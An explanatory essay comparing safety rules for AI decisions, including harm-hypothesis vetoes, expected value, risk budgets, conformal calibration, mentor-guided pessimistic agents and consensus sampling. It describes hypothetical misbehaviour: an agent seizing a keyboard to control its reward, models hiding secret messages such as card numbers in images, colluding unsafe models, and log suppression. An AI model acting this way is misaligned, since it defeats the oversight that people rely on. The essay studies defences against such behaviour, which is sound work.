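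Outside reviewers with no product to sell could examine these records. In certain circumstances, Anthropic's revised policy requires external experts with no major conflicts of interest to review its risk reports, with few or no redactions. When Anthropic announced the policy, this requirement did not yet apply to its models, though it was running pilots. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and a critical review would embarrass the company but not necessarily stop it.

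Experience with drug alerts suggests that reviewers can do this work fairly consistently if they agree on criteria. Reviewers' agreement was high within the studies that measured it, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But approval rates for similar alerts were as far apart as 12% and 68.2%, which suggests that two teams may reach very different results if their criteria or samples differ. A developer that is free to choose its reviewers could choose lenient ones.

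None of these measures stops customers from leaving for a rival that has no such rules, but rules that bind every competitor would. Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the company considers some safeguards impossible without collective action. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act are a start, since they call on developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But publishing a framework is much less demanding than keeping a costly hypothesis, and a company could comply with a lax framework.

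Requiring the same α for every system wouldn't provide equal protection either, because a system with more hypotheses generally needs a lower α. Regulators would do better to limit the chance that a system drops the true hypothesis, and to specify which hypotheses every system must consider.

Regulators would also need a way to retire hypotheses. When one company drops a hypothesis and nobody is harmed, its rivals gain some evidence that the hypothesis was wrong. If the law requires every company to keep it, they never get that evidence. This would be an unacceptable way to test a hypothesis about mass deaths, but without any test, a mistaken hypothesis that blocks a useful drug could survive for years. Regulators could allow supervised trials of the blocked actions when the possible harm is small and reversible.

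## Weighing a hypothesis by its probability instead of giving it a veto

Unlike a rule based on expected value, the single-hypothesis veto does not account for how large or how probable a harm is. It blocks an action whether the harm is a headache or a death, and whether the hypothesis behind it has a probability of 40% or 0.01%.

Suppose an action gains b if it is harmless and loses L if it is harmful, compared with the default action. If the probability of harm is p, the action is worth

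(1 − p) · b − p · L

on average. This is above zero when

p < b / (b + L).

Here p is an average over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A hypothesis under which the action is harmful always lowers the action's value, but it blocks the action only if its weight and the loss are large enough. The threshold for blocking the action therefore changes with the stakes, unlike the fixed thresholds that ethicists tried in the case of the two skiers.

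### The veto as insurance

An action that gains 1 if harmless and loses 99 if harmful breaks even at a 1% probability of harm. If one hypothesis with a weight of 0.1% predicts certain harm and all the others predict none, the action's expected value is 0.999 − 0.099, or 0.9. An expected-value rule would allow the action, but a veto would block it and lose that 0.9. If the hypothesis had a weight above 1%, both rules would block the action. The veto's extra loss therefore comes from actions that are harmful under some plausible hypothesis but whose overall probability of harm is below the break-even point.

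Now suppose the system's weight is too low and should be 2%. The action is then worth 0.98 − 1.98, or −1, and the veto was right. If the weight should be 0.5%, the action is still worth 0.5, and blocking it is a mistake. In this example, the veto helps only when the system's weight is too low by more than a factor of ten. In the exploding bandit, the weights were exact, so there was no such error to protect against, which may be why plain averaging did about as well as the threshold rule.

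Whether a veto is worthwhile as insurance against wrong probabilities depends on how they might be wrong. If the only possible error is that a risk estimated at 0.1% is really 2%, that error has to be about 47% likely before the average risk reaches 1%, the level at which the action stops being worthwhile. A complete failure of the method can change the decision at a much lower probability. A 1% chance that the system has misunderstood the situation and the action is certain to do harm raises the average risk to 1.1%, which is enough to rule out the action.

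Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very small probabilities deserve particular distrust. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

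Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and his co-authors think one in a thousand is optimistic for the chance of a flaw, judging by how often journals retract papers. They also consider whether a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. It could if the estimate was moderate, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

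This is a good reason to distrust a weight of 0.0001%, but it doesn't yet justify a veto, because a system can account for the chance of a flawed argument when it computes its average. A second, independent argument would then lower the estimated risk and might allow the action. Under a veto, the second argument would have no effect until the hypothesis fell below the plausibility threshold.

An agent that searches for useful actions also tends to find the ones whose risks it has underestimated. Suppose it considers 1,000 actions that each have a true risk of 2%, which is too high to accept, and its estimates are right for 990 but twenty times too low for the other ten. It rejects the 990 and takes some of the ten. Every action it takes is a mistake, although 99% of its estimates were correct. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues warn in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) of the same bias when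 developers choose the most ambitious system that still looks safe. The veto would block all ten actions in the example as long as the hypothesis that predicts the harm stayed in the plausible set.

### Choosing how much insurance to buy

*Conditional value-at-risk* is a compromise between averaging over every outcome and looking only at the worst. It is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. According to the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the measure approaches the worst outcome as that share shrinks towards zero. The notes also show that using it amounts to guarding against a range of probability distributions, which widens as the share shrinks.

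For the action with a gain of 1, a loss of 99 and a 0.1% hypothesis of certain harm, the results are:

| Share of worst outcomes in the average | Value of the action | Understatement of the weight that this covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | none |
| 50% | 0.8 | factor of 2 |
| 10% | 0 | factor of 10 |
| 1% | −9 | factor of 100 |
| 0.1% | −99 | factor of 1,000 |

Averaging over the worst 10% gives the same answer as multiplying the weight of the harmful hypothesis by ten. Designers who think their weights could be too low by a factor of five can average over the worst 20%, and the system may still take the action. A veto protects against errors of any size in the weights, as long as the hypothesis stays in the set, which seems like far more protection than most errands need.

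### When the possible loss has no limit

With a larger loss, expected value becomes as strict as the veto and then stricter. For the same 0.1% hypothesis and a gain of 1:

| Loss if harmful | Break-even risk | Average value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | −9 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | −999 |

At a loss of 999, the veto rule does no worse than the expected-value rule, and at larger losses both rules block the action. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.001% falls below a plausibility threshold of 0.004%, so it can't veto the action. But if the loss is 999,999, the action's expected value is −9, so the expected-value rule blocks an action that the veto rule would allow.

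The break-even risk falls toward zero as the possible loss grows, so if losses have no upper limit, any hypothesis with a positive weight can block any action by predicting a large enough disaster. The hypothesis then has a veto without even having to be plausible, which leads to the same paralysis as admitting every possible harm predicate. If gains have no limit either, an equally far-fetched hypothesis may predict an enormous benefit from the same action, and the decision then depends on the ratio of two tiny weights that nobody can estimate.

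Philosophers call the general problem *fanaticism*. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates it with a series of trades, each offering ten times as many years of happy life in exchange for a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies soon afterwards. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every option is unappealing. A theory must either give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vastly better, or pass up any gain, however large, to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

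A designer can cap the loss at, say, a million times the gain from an ordinary action. The break-even risk then never falls below about one in a million, but above the cap a disaster that kills ten thousand people counts the same as one that kills ten million. The other common remedy is to round very small probabilities down to zero, as the plausibility threshold does with small weights. This can go wrong when a risk is spread over many hypotheses. Suppose 1,000 variants of one theory each have a weight of 0.003% and predict certain harm, while a single hypothesis with the remaining 97% predicts none. With a threshold of 0.004%, none of the variants has a veto, and the system may take an action with a 3% chance of harm. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 99, that action has an expected value of −2, so a system that used expected value without rounding would block it.

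### Vetoes for severe harm, sliding thresholds and risk budgets

One compromise keeps the veto for catastrophic or irreversible harms and weighs all other harms by expected value. Bengio's original rule was already limited to major harm. "Irreversible" is too broad on its own, since posting a letter and telling the elderly woman's daughter about the missed dose are both irreversible. The designers therefore need a way to correctly identify severe cases before the AI acts.

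In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) sorts software agents' actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments that bind an outside party. An action's class depends on what it changes, regardless of how the agent describes it. The system charges a price for each action against a limited reserve. If the reserve can't cover the price, the system uses the default for that class. Overwriting a record becomes a dry run that only displays the change, deleting data becomes a log entry, and a large payment becomes a draft for a person to approve. The line between small and large payments stays fixed regardless of the size of the reserve, so a well-funded agent can't treat a large refund as a small one.

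If the system classes too many harmless actions as irreversible, drafts pile up and somebody complains, but if it classes an irreversible action as reversible, the mistake can go unnoticed until somebody tries to undo the damage. Recovery requires people to notice the harm and repair it. If they notice 90% of cases and can repair 80% of those, then 28% of "reversible" harms are permanent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that an attacker may suppress the logs, which makes recovery least likely when the damage is greatest.

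A second compromise lowers the acceptable probability as the severity rises, which is what the break-even formula does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a principle of this kind for AI risk, modeled on the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*. It considers the objection that claiming a big enough disaster would prohibit almost anything, and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That reply may settle the case of AI as a whole, but it doesn't help a system that has to judge thousands of separate actions, many of which have a tiny claimed probability of a huge disaster.

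The designers have to estimate the gain, the loss and a small probability, and errors in any of these can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose each action has a 0.05% risk of an accident and gains 1 if there is none. If the designers put the loss from an accident at 999 when it is really 9,999, they will calculate an expected value of 0.5 per action when the true value is −4. The system still has a 61% chance of taking 1,000 of these actions without an accident, and its record would then contain only gains.

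Neither compromise limits the total risk from many individually acceptable actions, so designers might add a risk budget, which counts each action's risk toward a running total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents working for one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate a total exposure of $250,000. A price alert then gave them all a reason to buy at once. Checks on individual purchases approved every order, and the total exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. With a shared budget, the total stayed within the limit in every run.

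The budget allowed all the ordinary purchases before the alert but only 14% of those in the rush. Once the agents had used it up, later purchases had to wait until it was renewed. Renewal keeps a budget from stopping the system permanently, as Huemer's fixed limit would have stopped the courts, but it leaves no limit on the total over several periods. In another test, 72% of the purchases in a campaign spread over three periods went through.

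Somebody also has to set the right charge for each action. When Mohammadi set the charges at half their proper level, the real exposure went over the limit in 32% of runs while the accounts looked fine. Charges at four times the proper level let through only 5% of the proposed value, which any user would notice. It is therefore sensible to err on the high side, where mistakes are easier to notice. Waiting for losses and then halting everything was no substitute, because when losses were observed 50 time steps late, the exposure reached 2.2 times the limit.

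The hardest problem for a risk budget is that risks often share a cause. In one test, the same alert that set off the buying also made the purchases harder to reverse, and the exposure went over the limit in 59% of runs. Harm hypotheses create this problem in an extreme form. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that are all harmful under one hypothesis with a weight of 0.1% and harmless under the others. The risks add up to 100% of the budget's total, but there is a 99.9% chance that none of the actions does harm and a 0.1% chance that they all do. If the risks were independent, the expected number of harms would still be one, but there would be a 63% chance of at least one harm and almost no chance of more than five. A budget for harm hypotheses would therefore have to record which hypothesis each risk comes from as well as the total.

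### Calibration from observed outcomes

All these rules except the veto require somewhat reliable probabilities. Forecasts are *calibrated* if harm follows 1% of the time when the forecast is 1%, and likewise for every other value. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) sets out which rule suits which kind of knowledge. With calibrated forecasts, an agent that wants the best average result should act as if the forecasts were correct. If the agent knows only that a set of outcomes has, say, a 95% probability of containing the true one, and it wants a guarantee that holds that often, it should choose the action whose worst result across that set is least bad. This second rule resembles the veto, but it always selects an action.

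*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that the first rule applies even to imperfect forecasts, as long as they are calibrated with respect to the decisions that depend on them. It also tests a more cautious rule on two datasets and finds that the caution reduces performance only slightly, even when conditions are ideal.

One can also skip the forecasts and calibrate the decisions themselves. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single setting λ that makes the system bolder as it rises. After each decision the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

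λ(next) = λ + η · (ε − ℓ).

Here ε is the average loss people are prepared to accept and η is the step size. With ε at 5% and η at 0.1, a harm with a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095 and each harmless decision raises it by 0.005, so λ takes nineteen harmless decisions to recover from one harm.

After t decisions, the average loss is at most

ε + ( (λ₁ − λ_safe) / η + K ) / t,

where λ₁ is the starting value. The guarantee requires a cautious setting, λ_safe, below which the average loss falls to an acceptable level within K steps. If λ₁ is 1 above λ_safe and K is 1, the limit is 16% after 100 decisions, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000.

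The guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. It requires far less than the Bayesian guardrail, because it doesn't use a prior or a posterior and the set of hypotheses need not include the true one. But it does require a safe setting, which an insulin pump may not have. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) extends the method to several agents, but still requires a safe setting and still requires that the system eventually learn what happened. A harm that nobody can detect is counted as zero loss, which makes the system less cautious.

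Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a busy area, using video of real pedestrians. It was supposed to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. Some of the results were:

| Planner | Time to arrive | Average distance | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | yes |
| Calibrated, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | yes |
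| Calibrated, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | no |
| Conservative | never | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | no |

Like a system under the veto, the conservative planner hurt nobody but never reached its destination. The calibrated planner crossed safely with a large step size, but with a small one it hit a pedestrian, even though its average distance was well above the target. This is only one scene, but it shows that a good average doesn't rule out a collision.

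An average rate of harm can also look acceptable when one kind of action is dangerous and the rest are safe. Suppose a medical system prescribes a painkiller to 950 patients and harms none, and recommends surgery for 50 and harms 40. Its overall rate of harm is 4%, which would satisfy a 5% limit. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the limit to hold for each action separately, so this system would fail on surgery. The method works for a fixed list of actions with enough data on each, so it is better suited to choosing among standard treatments than to inventing new ones.

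Prinster and colleagues start from an existing system that people already know to be acceptably safe, and use its record to decide how far a new system may depart from it. If the new system would choose an action three times as often as the old one, each past harm from that action counts three times. The method then limits how much more likely any action can become, so that the expected loss stays within the user's tolerance. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work. But an action that the old system never took has no record, and multiplying its probability of zero still gives zero, so novel actions remain blocked, as they often do under the veto.

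None of these methods can be tuned on a harm that must never happen. In the update rule of Lekeufack and colleagues, the system accepts more risk after every harmless decision, and only a loss makes it accept less. Setting ε to zero stops the increase, but the guarantee then limits only the total number of harms, to eleven in the numerical example above.

Testing in advance runs into the same difficulty. *agent-risk* (2026) gives a lower bound on the average number of trials needed to certify that an agent's rate of harm, q, is below a limit q\*. If the test may be wrong 5% of the time in either direction, the bound is

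kl(0.95, 0.05) / kl(q, q\*),

where kl is the relative entropy between two probabilities. For an agent whose true rate is a tenth of the limit, this comes to about 390 trials when the limit is 1% and about four million when it is one in a million. In both cases, that many real trials would cause about 0.4 harms on average. This is tolerable if the harm is a dropped parcel, but not if it is a pandemic.

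Sometimes a milder event gives enough warning. The robot became more careful by learning from its distance to pedestrians, without having to hit anyone. An insulin pump could likewise learn from slightly low blood sugar, well before the woman is in danger. This works only if the warning comes before the harm and is closely related to it. An engineered virus may give no such warning before its release, so the designers would have to rely on arguments about its risk, and those arguments may contain the kind of flaw that Ord and his co-authors describe.

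## Learning from a mentor and requiring only partial agreement

A system can't learn by trial and error how likely a harm is if the harm gives no warning. The system may still do useful work if it learns from a mentor who already acts safely, or if it stops requiring every hypothesis to agree that an action is safe.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-seeking agent with many world-models that predict its observations and rewards. The agent adds models to a set, starting with the most likely, until the set holds more than a share β of its belief. It then follows the policy whose worst result across the set is best. The set resembles I^α from the Bayesian guardrail, except that the designers fix the set's total weight instead of the weight each model needs to be included.

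Suppose the errand-runner has to collect tablets from one of two pharmacies, and rewards run from 0 to 1:

| World-model | Weight | New pharmacy | Usual pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new pharmacy is better | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The new pharmacy mixes up orders | 26% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both have a contaminated batch | 4% | 0 | 0 |

With β at 60%, the first world-model is enough by itself, and the agent goes to the new pharmacy. With β at 95%, the set also includes the second, and the agent goes to the usual pharmacy because 0.6 is a better worst case than 0.1. With β at 97%, the set includes all three and every option has a worst case of zero, so the agent defers to a *mentor*, a person or policy already known to be safe, who chooses the action.

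The agent also defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better. At each step it randomly draws a world-model and a guess at the mentor's policy, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose β is 95%, the agent is sure that the mentor would use the new pharmacy, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent draws the first world-model 70% of the time, and the mentor's advantage is 0.3 when it does. That advantage exceeds the margin 15% of the time, so the agent defers on about 10% of such errands.

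Asking the mentor gives the agent evidence it would never collect by itself, so it can drop false vetoes it would otherwise keep forever. If the mentor uses the new pharmacy and the right tablets arrive, the agent gives less weight to the second world-model. Once the first has more than 95% of the weight, the agent goes to the new pharmacy without asking.

### What the agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor tends to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the agent's world-models include the true world and its mentor-models include the mentor's policy. The first condition is Bengio's first premise, and the second is a similar assumption about the mentor.

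The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, simple enough for a program within set limits of time and memory to recognise. The agent's world-models then include a doomed copy of the true world, in which everything is the same until E happens and all rewards are zero afterwards. While the doomed copy is in the set, any policy that immediately brings about E has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers. If w is the copy's prior weight, the chance that the agent is ever the one to make E happen for the first time is at most

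(1 − β) / w.

Nobody has to define E or recognise it as bad. The designers need only a limit on how complicated it is.

Like the confusion hypothesis, the doomed copy fits all the evidence, because it makes the same predictions as the true world until E happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause the first engineered pandemic, but it will probably not cause the first cure for a disease either, because both are unprecedented. The mentor can remove this block by causing E once, since rewards that stay above zero afterward refute the doomed copy. But if the mentor causes a disaster by mistake, the guarantee against unprecedented events no longer stops the agent from repeating it.

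A sufficiently pessimistic agent also probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program within the limits can check this. It can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to pick between "heads", worth 1, and "tails", worth ½. At every level of β below 1, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

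The same example shows a gap in the safety result. With probability 1, an observer who watches the choices will eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased, and that is itself an unprecedented event. The theorem still holds because it only covers who takes the final step. With β close to 1, the mentor probably makes the last choice that convinces the observer, after the agent has deferred. In a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen adds that the result covers actions that cause E immediately. "An action that will eventually cause E" is also an event, but recognising it may take more computation than the limits allow. For that reason, the guarantee might not cover a material that causes cancer after twenty years.

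### How pessimistic the agent has to be

At 99% pessimism (β = 0.99), the formula guarantees a failure rate below 5% only for events whose doomed copy has a prior weight of at least 20%, and few events could qualify. Under a simplicity prior, if the true world takes 100 bits to describe and the event takes another 50, the copy's weight is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so the same guarantee requires 1 − β to be below 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷.

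Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world starts with a large weight. This helps a lot, but it can't change the odds between the true world and its doomed copy. The 50 bits for the event still count, and 1 − β must still be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Cohen writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it acts, and is almost certainly less likely to outperform a human mentor. The agent is also "definitely not tractable", since it has to compute a posterior over an enormous class of world-models and then plan against the worst of them. Any practical version would be an approximation, and the safety results might not hold for it.

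The case for a milder setting is informal. Cohen and Hutter think people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen, so a 99% pessimistic agent could still outdo them. Cohen also expects moderate pessimism to prevent one important kind of failure. Suppose the agent has two world-models, one in which reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard looks excellent under the second model but poor under the first. If both are in the set, the agent leaves the keyboard alone, much as keeping "harm occurred" in the plausible set protects the fall-detecting pendant. The argument requires only that the first model have a reasonable weight, though Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it is not a proof.

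### How long the agent must keep asking

None of these results gives a timetable. Cohen and Hutter report that nobody had found finite-time performance bounds for agents in fully general environments. Bounds on *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with a better policy, are impossible in such environments because the agent may fall into a trap it can't leave.

Plaut and colleagues showed in 2024 why a mentor isn't enough by itself. In one example, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. One of two actions is right in each section, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help with the others. An agent that faces a million random situations and asks 1,000 questions can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections, and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds at most a 0.005% risk of catastrophe, but there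 are so many that the agent has only about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for a learnable mentor by assuming that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses advice from a situation at distance D, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L · D compared with using the right advice, where L is a constant. The agent learns to predict the mentor by asking at random moments. It also asks whenever it hasn't seen the mentor take the predicted action in a close enough situation.

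Over a longer run this agent makes more mistakes, but it sets a stricter distance limit, so each mistake adds less risk. If situations differ in one dimension, L is 1, and other constants and logarithms are ignored, the agent makes about 10 mistakes over 10,000 decisions. Each adds at most 0.01 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.1. Over 100 million decisions it makes about 100 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.0001, so the total is at most about 0.01.

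The difficulty is the number of dimensions, n. In a run of T decisions, the bound on the share that the agent refers to its mentor is proportional to T to the power −1/(2n + 2). With the constants again set to 1, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share referred in a million decisions | Decisions needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

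These are upper bounds, and an agent could need far less help if the situations it meets are mostly alike. But a description of a patient easily has more than ten dimensions, and for such cases the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's requests for help will ever become rare.

The assumption about similar situations can also fail. Two patients on the island may look almost identical, except that penicillin would kill one of them. The agent needs a measure of distance that puts them far apart, so somebody must already know that allergies matter. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent only needs to detect unfamiliar situations, which they consider easier than fully describing what matters.

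The agent observes only what the mentor does, never harm or reward, so its behaviour doesn't depend on any account of harm. The safety bound therefore holds simultaneously for every account that satisfies the assumption about similar situations. If injury, consent and welfare all satisfy it, the errand-runner does nearly as well as its mentor under all three, without keeping a set of plausible accounts or letting any one of them block an action. It can book the flu jab if the mentor would. But it also repeats the mentor's errors, and an action that is harmful under one account is still harmful when the agent copies it.

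The 2025 paper extends this from safety to reward, proving that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even when some mistakes are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first such proof for an unlimited number of possible situations. The proof guarantees only that the agent catches up with the mentor. They report that a 2019 result by Kosoy allows an agent to do better than a mentor who always acts safely and has some chance of choosing the best action, but that result needs finite numbers of situations and hypotheses.

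### Consensus sampling

A system without a mentor can instead require only partial agreement. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) do this for models that generate text or images in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They address harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. They assume that at least s of their k models are safe, without knowing which.

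The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and works out how probable that output is under each of the k models. It accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R failures it abstains. Suppose there are three models and s is 2. An output with probabilities of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2% under the three models has a 90% chance of acceptance. A picture with a hidden message might have a probability of 90% under the model that hid it and one in a million under each of the other two. The picture's chance of acceptance is about one in 300,000.

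For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability that the algorithm returns one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If the two safest models each have a one in a million risk, the probability with five rounds is at most five in a million. As with the mentor, the guarantee covers every definition of "unsafe" at once. The bound applies to a single prompt, so risks add up over repeated use.

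The setting s runs from a veto to an average. If s equals k, the algorithm always accepts the first output, which is the same as using a random model. If s is 1, acceptance depends on the lowest probability alone, so one model can force abstention by giving zero probability to everything the others produce. This is the single-hypothesis veto. With five models, the choice looks like this:

| s | Unsafe models the risk bound tolerates | Models that can together force abstention |
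|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | none |

Setting s = 3 seems the natural compromise, because two bad models then cannot break the risk bound or stop the system, as long as the three safe models overlap.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on that overlap. Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities. Each round succeeds with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. With Z at 0.2, moving from 5 rounds to 10 cuts abstention from 33% to 11% and doubles the risk bound. The bound exaggerates the added danger, though. Kalai and colleagues also show how to calculate the exact worst-case factor, which is the chance of an answer divided by Z:

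| Rounds | Abstention | Risk bound | Exact worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 33% | 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1% | 20 | 4.9 |
| No limit | 0% | none | 5 |

If the designers know that Z is 0.2, they may as well let the algorithm run until it accepts something. The limit on rounds matters when Z could be tiny. If Z is 0.001, running without a limit could multiply the risk by 1,000. With a limit of ten rounds, the factor stays below 10 and the algorithm abstains 99% of the time.

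### When safe models don't overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were ordinary samples from the image model Janus-Pro-7B. The third used the same model to hide a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. Its abstention rate was 37% with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%.

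This was close to the easiest possible case, because the two safe sources were identical. Each ordinary picture had the same probability under both and almost none under the third, which makes Z one half. The expected abstention rates are then 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the results are consistent with them. In a second test, on 64-bit strings, the two safe sources differed slightly. The algorithm suppressed long hidden messages more strongly than short ones, which safe sources often produce by chance.

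Separately trained language models may overlap very little, even if all of them are harmless. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened with identical training methods. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two equally good words, and one picks the first word 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. If the choices are independent, the models overlap by 80% after one choice, 53% after ten, about 4% after a hundred and less than 0.004% after five hundred. Real models overlap somewhat more because they tend to keep to a convention once they have started using it. But a disagreement over punctuation could still cause a false veto of a safe essay.

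This problem is much smaller for short answers, because two models that each have to answer yes or no, or choose one of six errands, can easily overlap. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer, with short hints from larger ones. A designer can also multiply every acceptance probability by some factor, capping each at 1, but this raises the risk bound by the same factor.

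### Removing abstention

A follow-up from December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), claims to keep the safety guarantee without abstaining at all. After R rejections, its algorithm returns to the rejected outputs and releases one. The bound on risk becomes

R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the probability that a forced output is unsafe. According to the paper, the second term is negligible, which in cryptography means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as a security setting λ grows.

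That would require R to grow with λ. But the final guarantee also requires R to be no larger than the number of models, so with a fixed number of models the second term can't keep shrinking. If Z is 0.2, R is five, the safe-model risk is one in a million and a forced output has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the first term is 0.0005% and the second is 3.3%, more than 6,000 times as large. Reducing (1 − Z)^R to one in a million would take 62 rounds, and so at least 62 models. This assumes that Z stays at 0.2 as the number of models grows, but the proof shows only that Z is above zero.

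Kalai and colleagues' results rule out any real improvement of this kind. They prove that any method that always answers has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z, and that only one distribution of outputs achieves 1/Z. Their original algorithm produces that distribution when it runs without a limit on rounds, so a designer who must have an answer and has enough overlap can use the original. With no overlap, no method that always answers has a finite bound.

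The rule for choosing the forced output makes the problem worse in the image experiment. It takes the s rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, or all of them if there are fewer, and releases the one with the largest total probability under the k − s models that assign it the highest probability. With three models and s at 2, this is the output with the highest probability under any single model, and the model that hides the credit card number assigns its own picture a probability of 1. By calculation, the follow-up would release a hidden number in 33% of cases with one round, 22% with two, 9% with three and 4% with four, whereas the original would abstain.

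*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a fivefold improvement in its "safe rate", the share of runs that end with an output from a safe model. An abstention counts against this rate. Separating abstentions from outputs of unsafe models gives a different picture:

| Setting | Original: safe model | Original: unsafe model | Original: abstained | Follow-up: safe model | Follow-up: unsafe model |
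|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20% | 8% | 72% | 83% | 17% |
| Half the models unsafe | 16% | 12% | 73% | 81% | 19% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1% | 16% | 83% | 68% | 32% |

The follow-up gives more answers from safe models, and a larger share of its answers come from them. But in the first and third settings, it releases an output from an unsafe model about twice as often as the original does. The measure is rough, since an unsafe model can produce a harmless output, and the unsafe models in the test were artificial. The extra answers might be worth having for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but abstaining in 72% of cases may be better if a single output from an unsafe model could be catastrophic.
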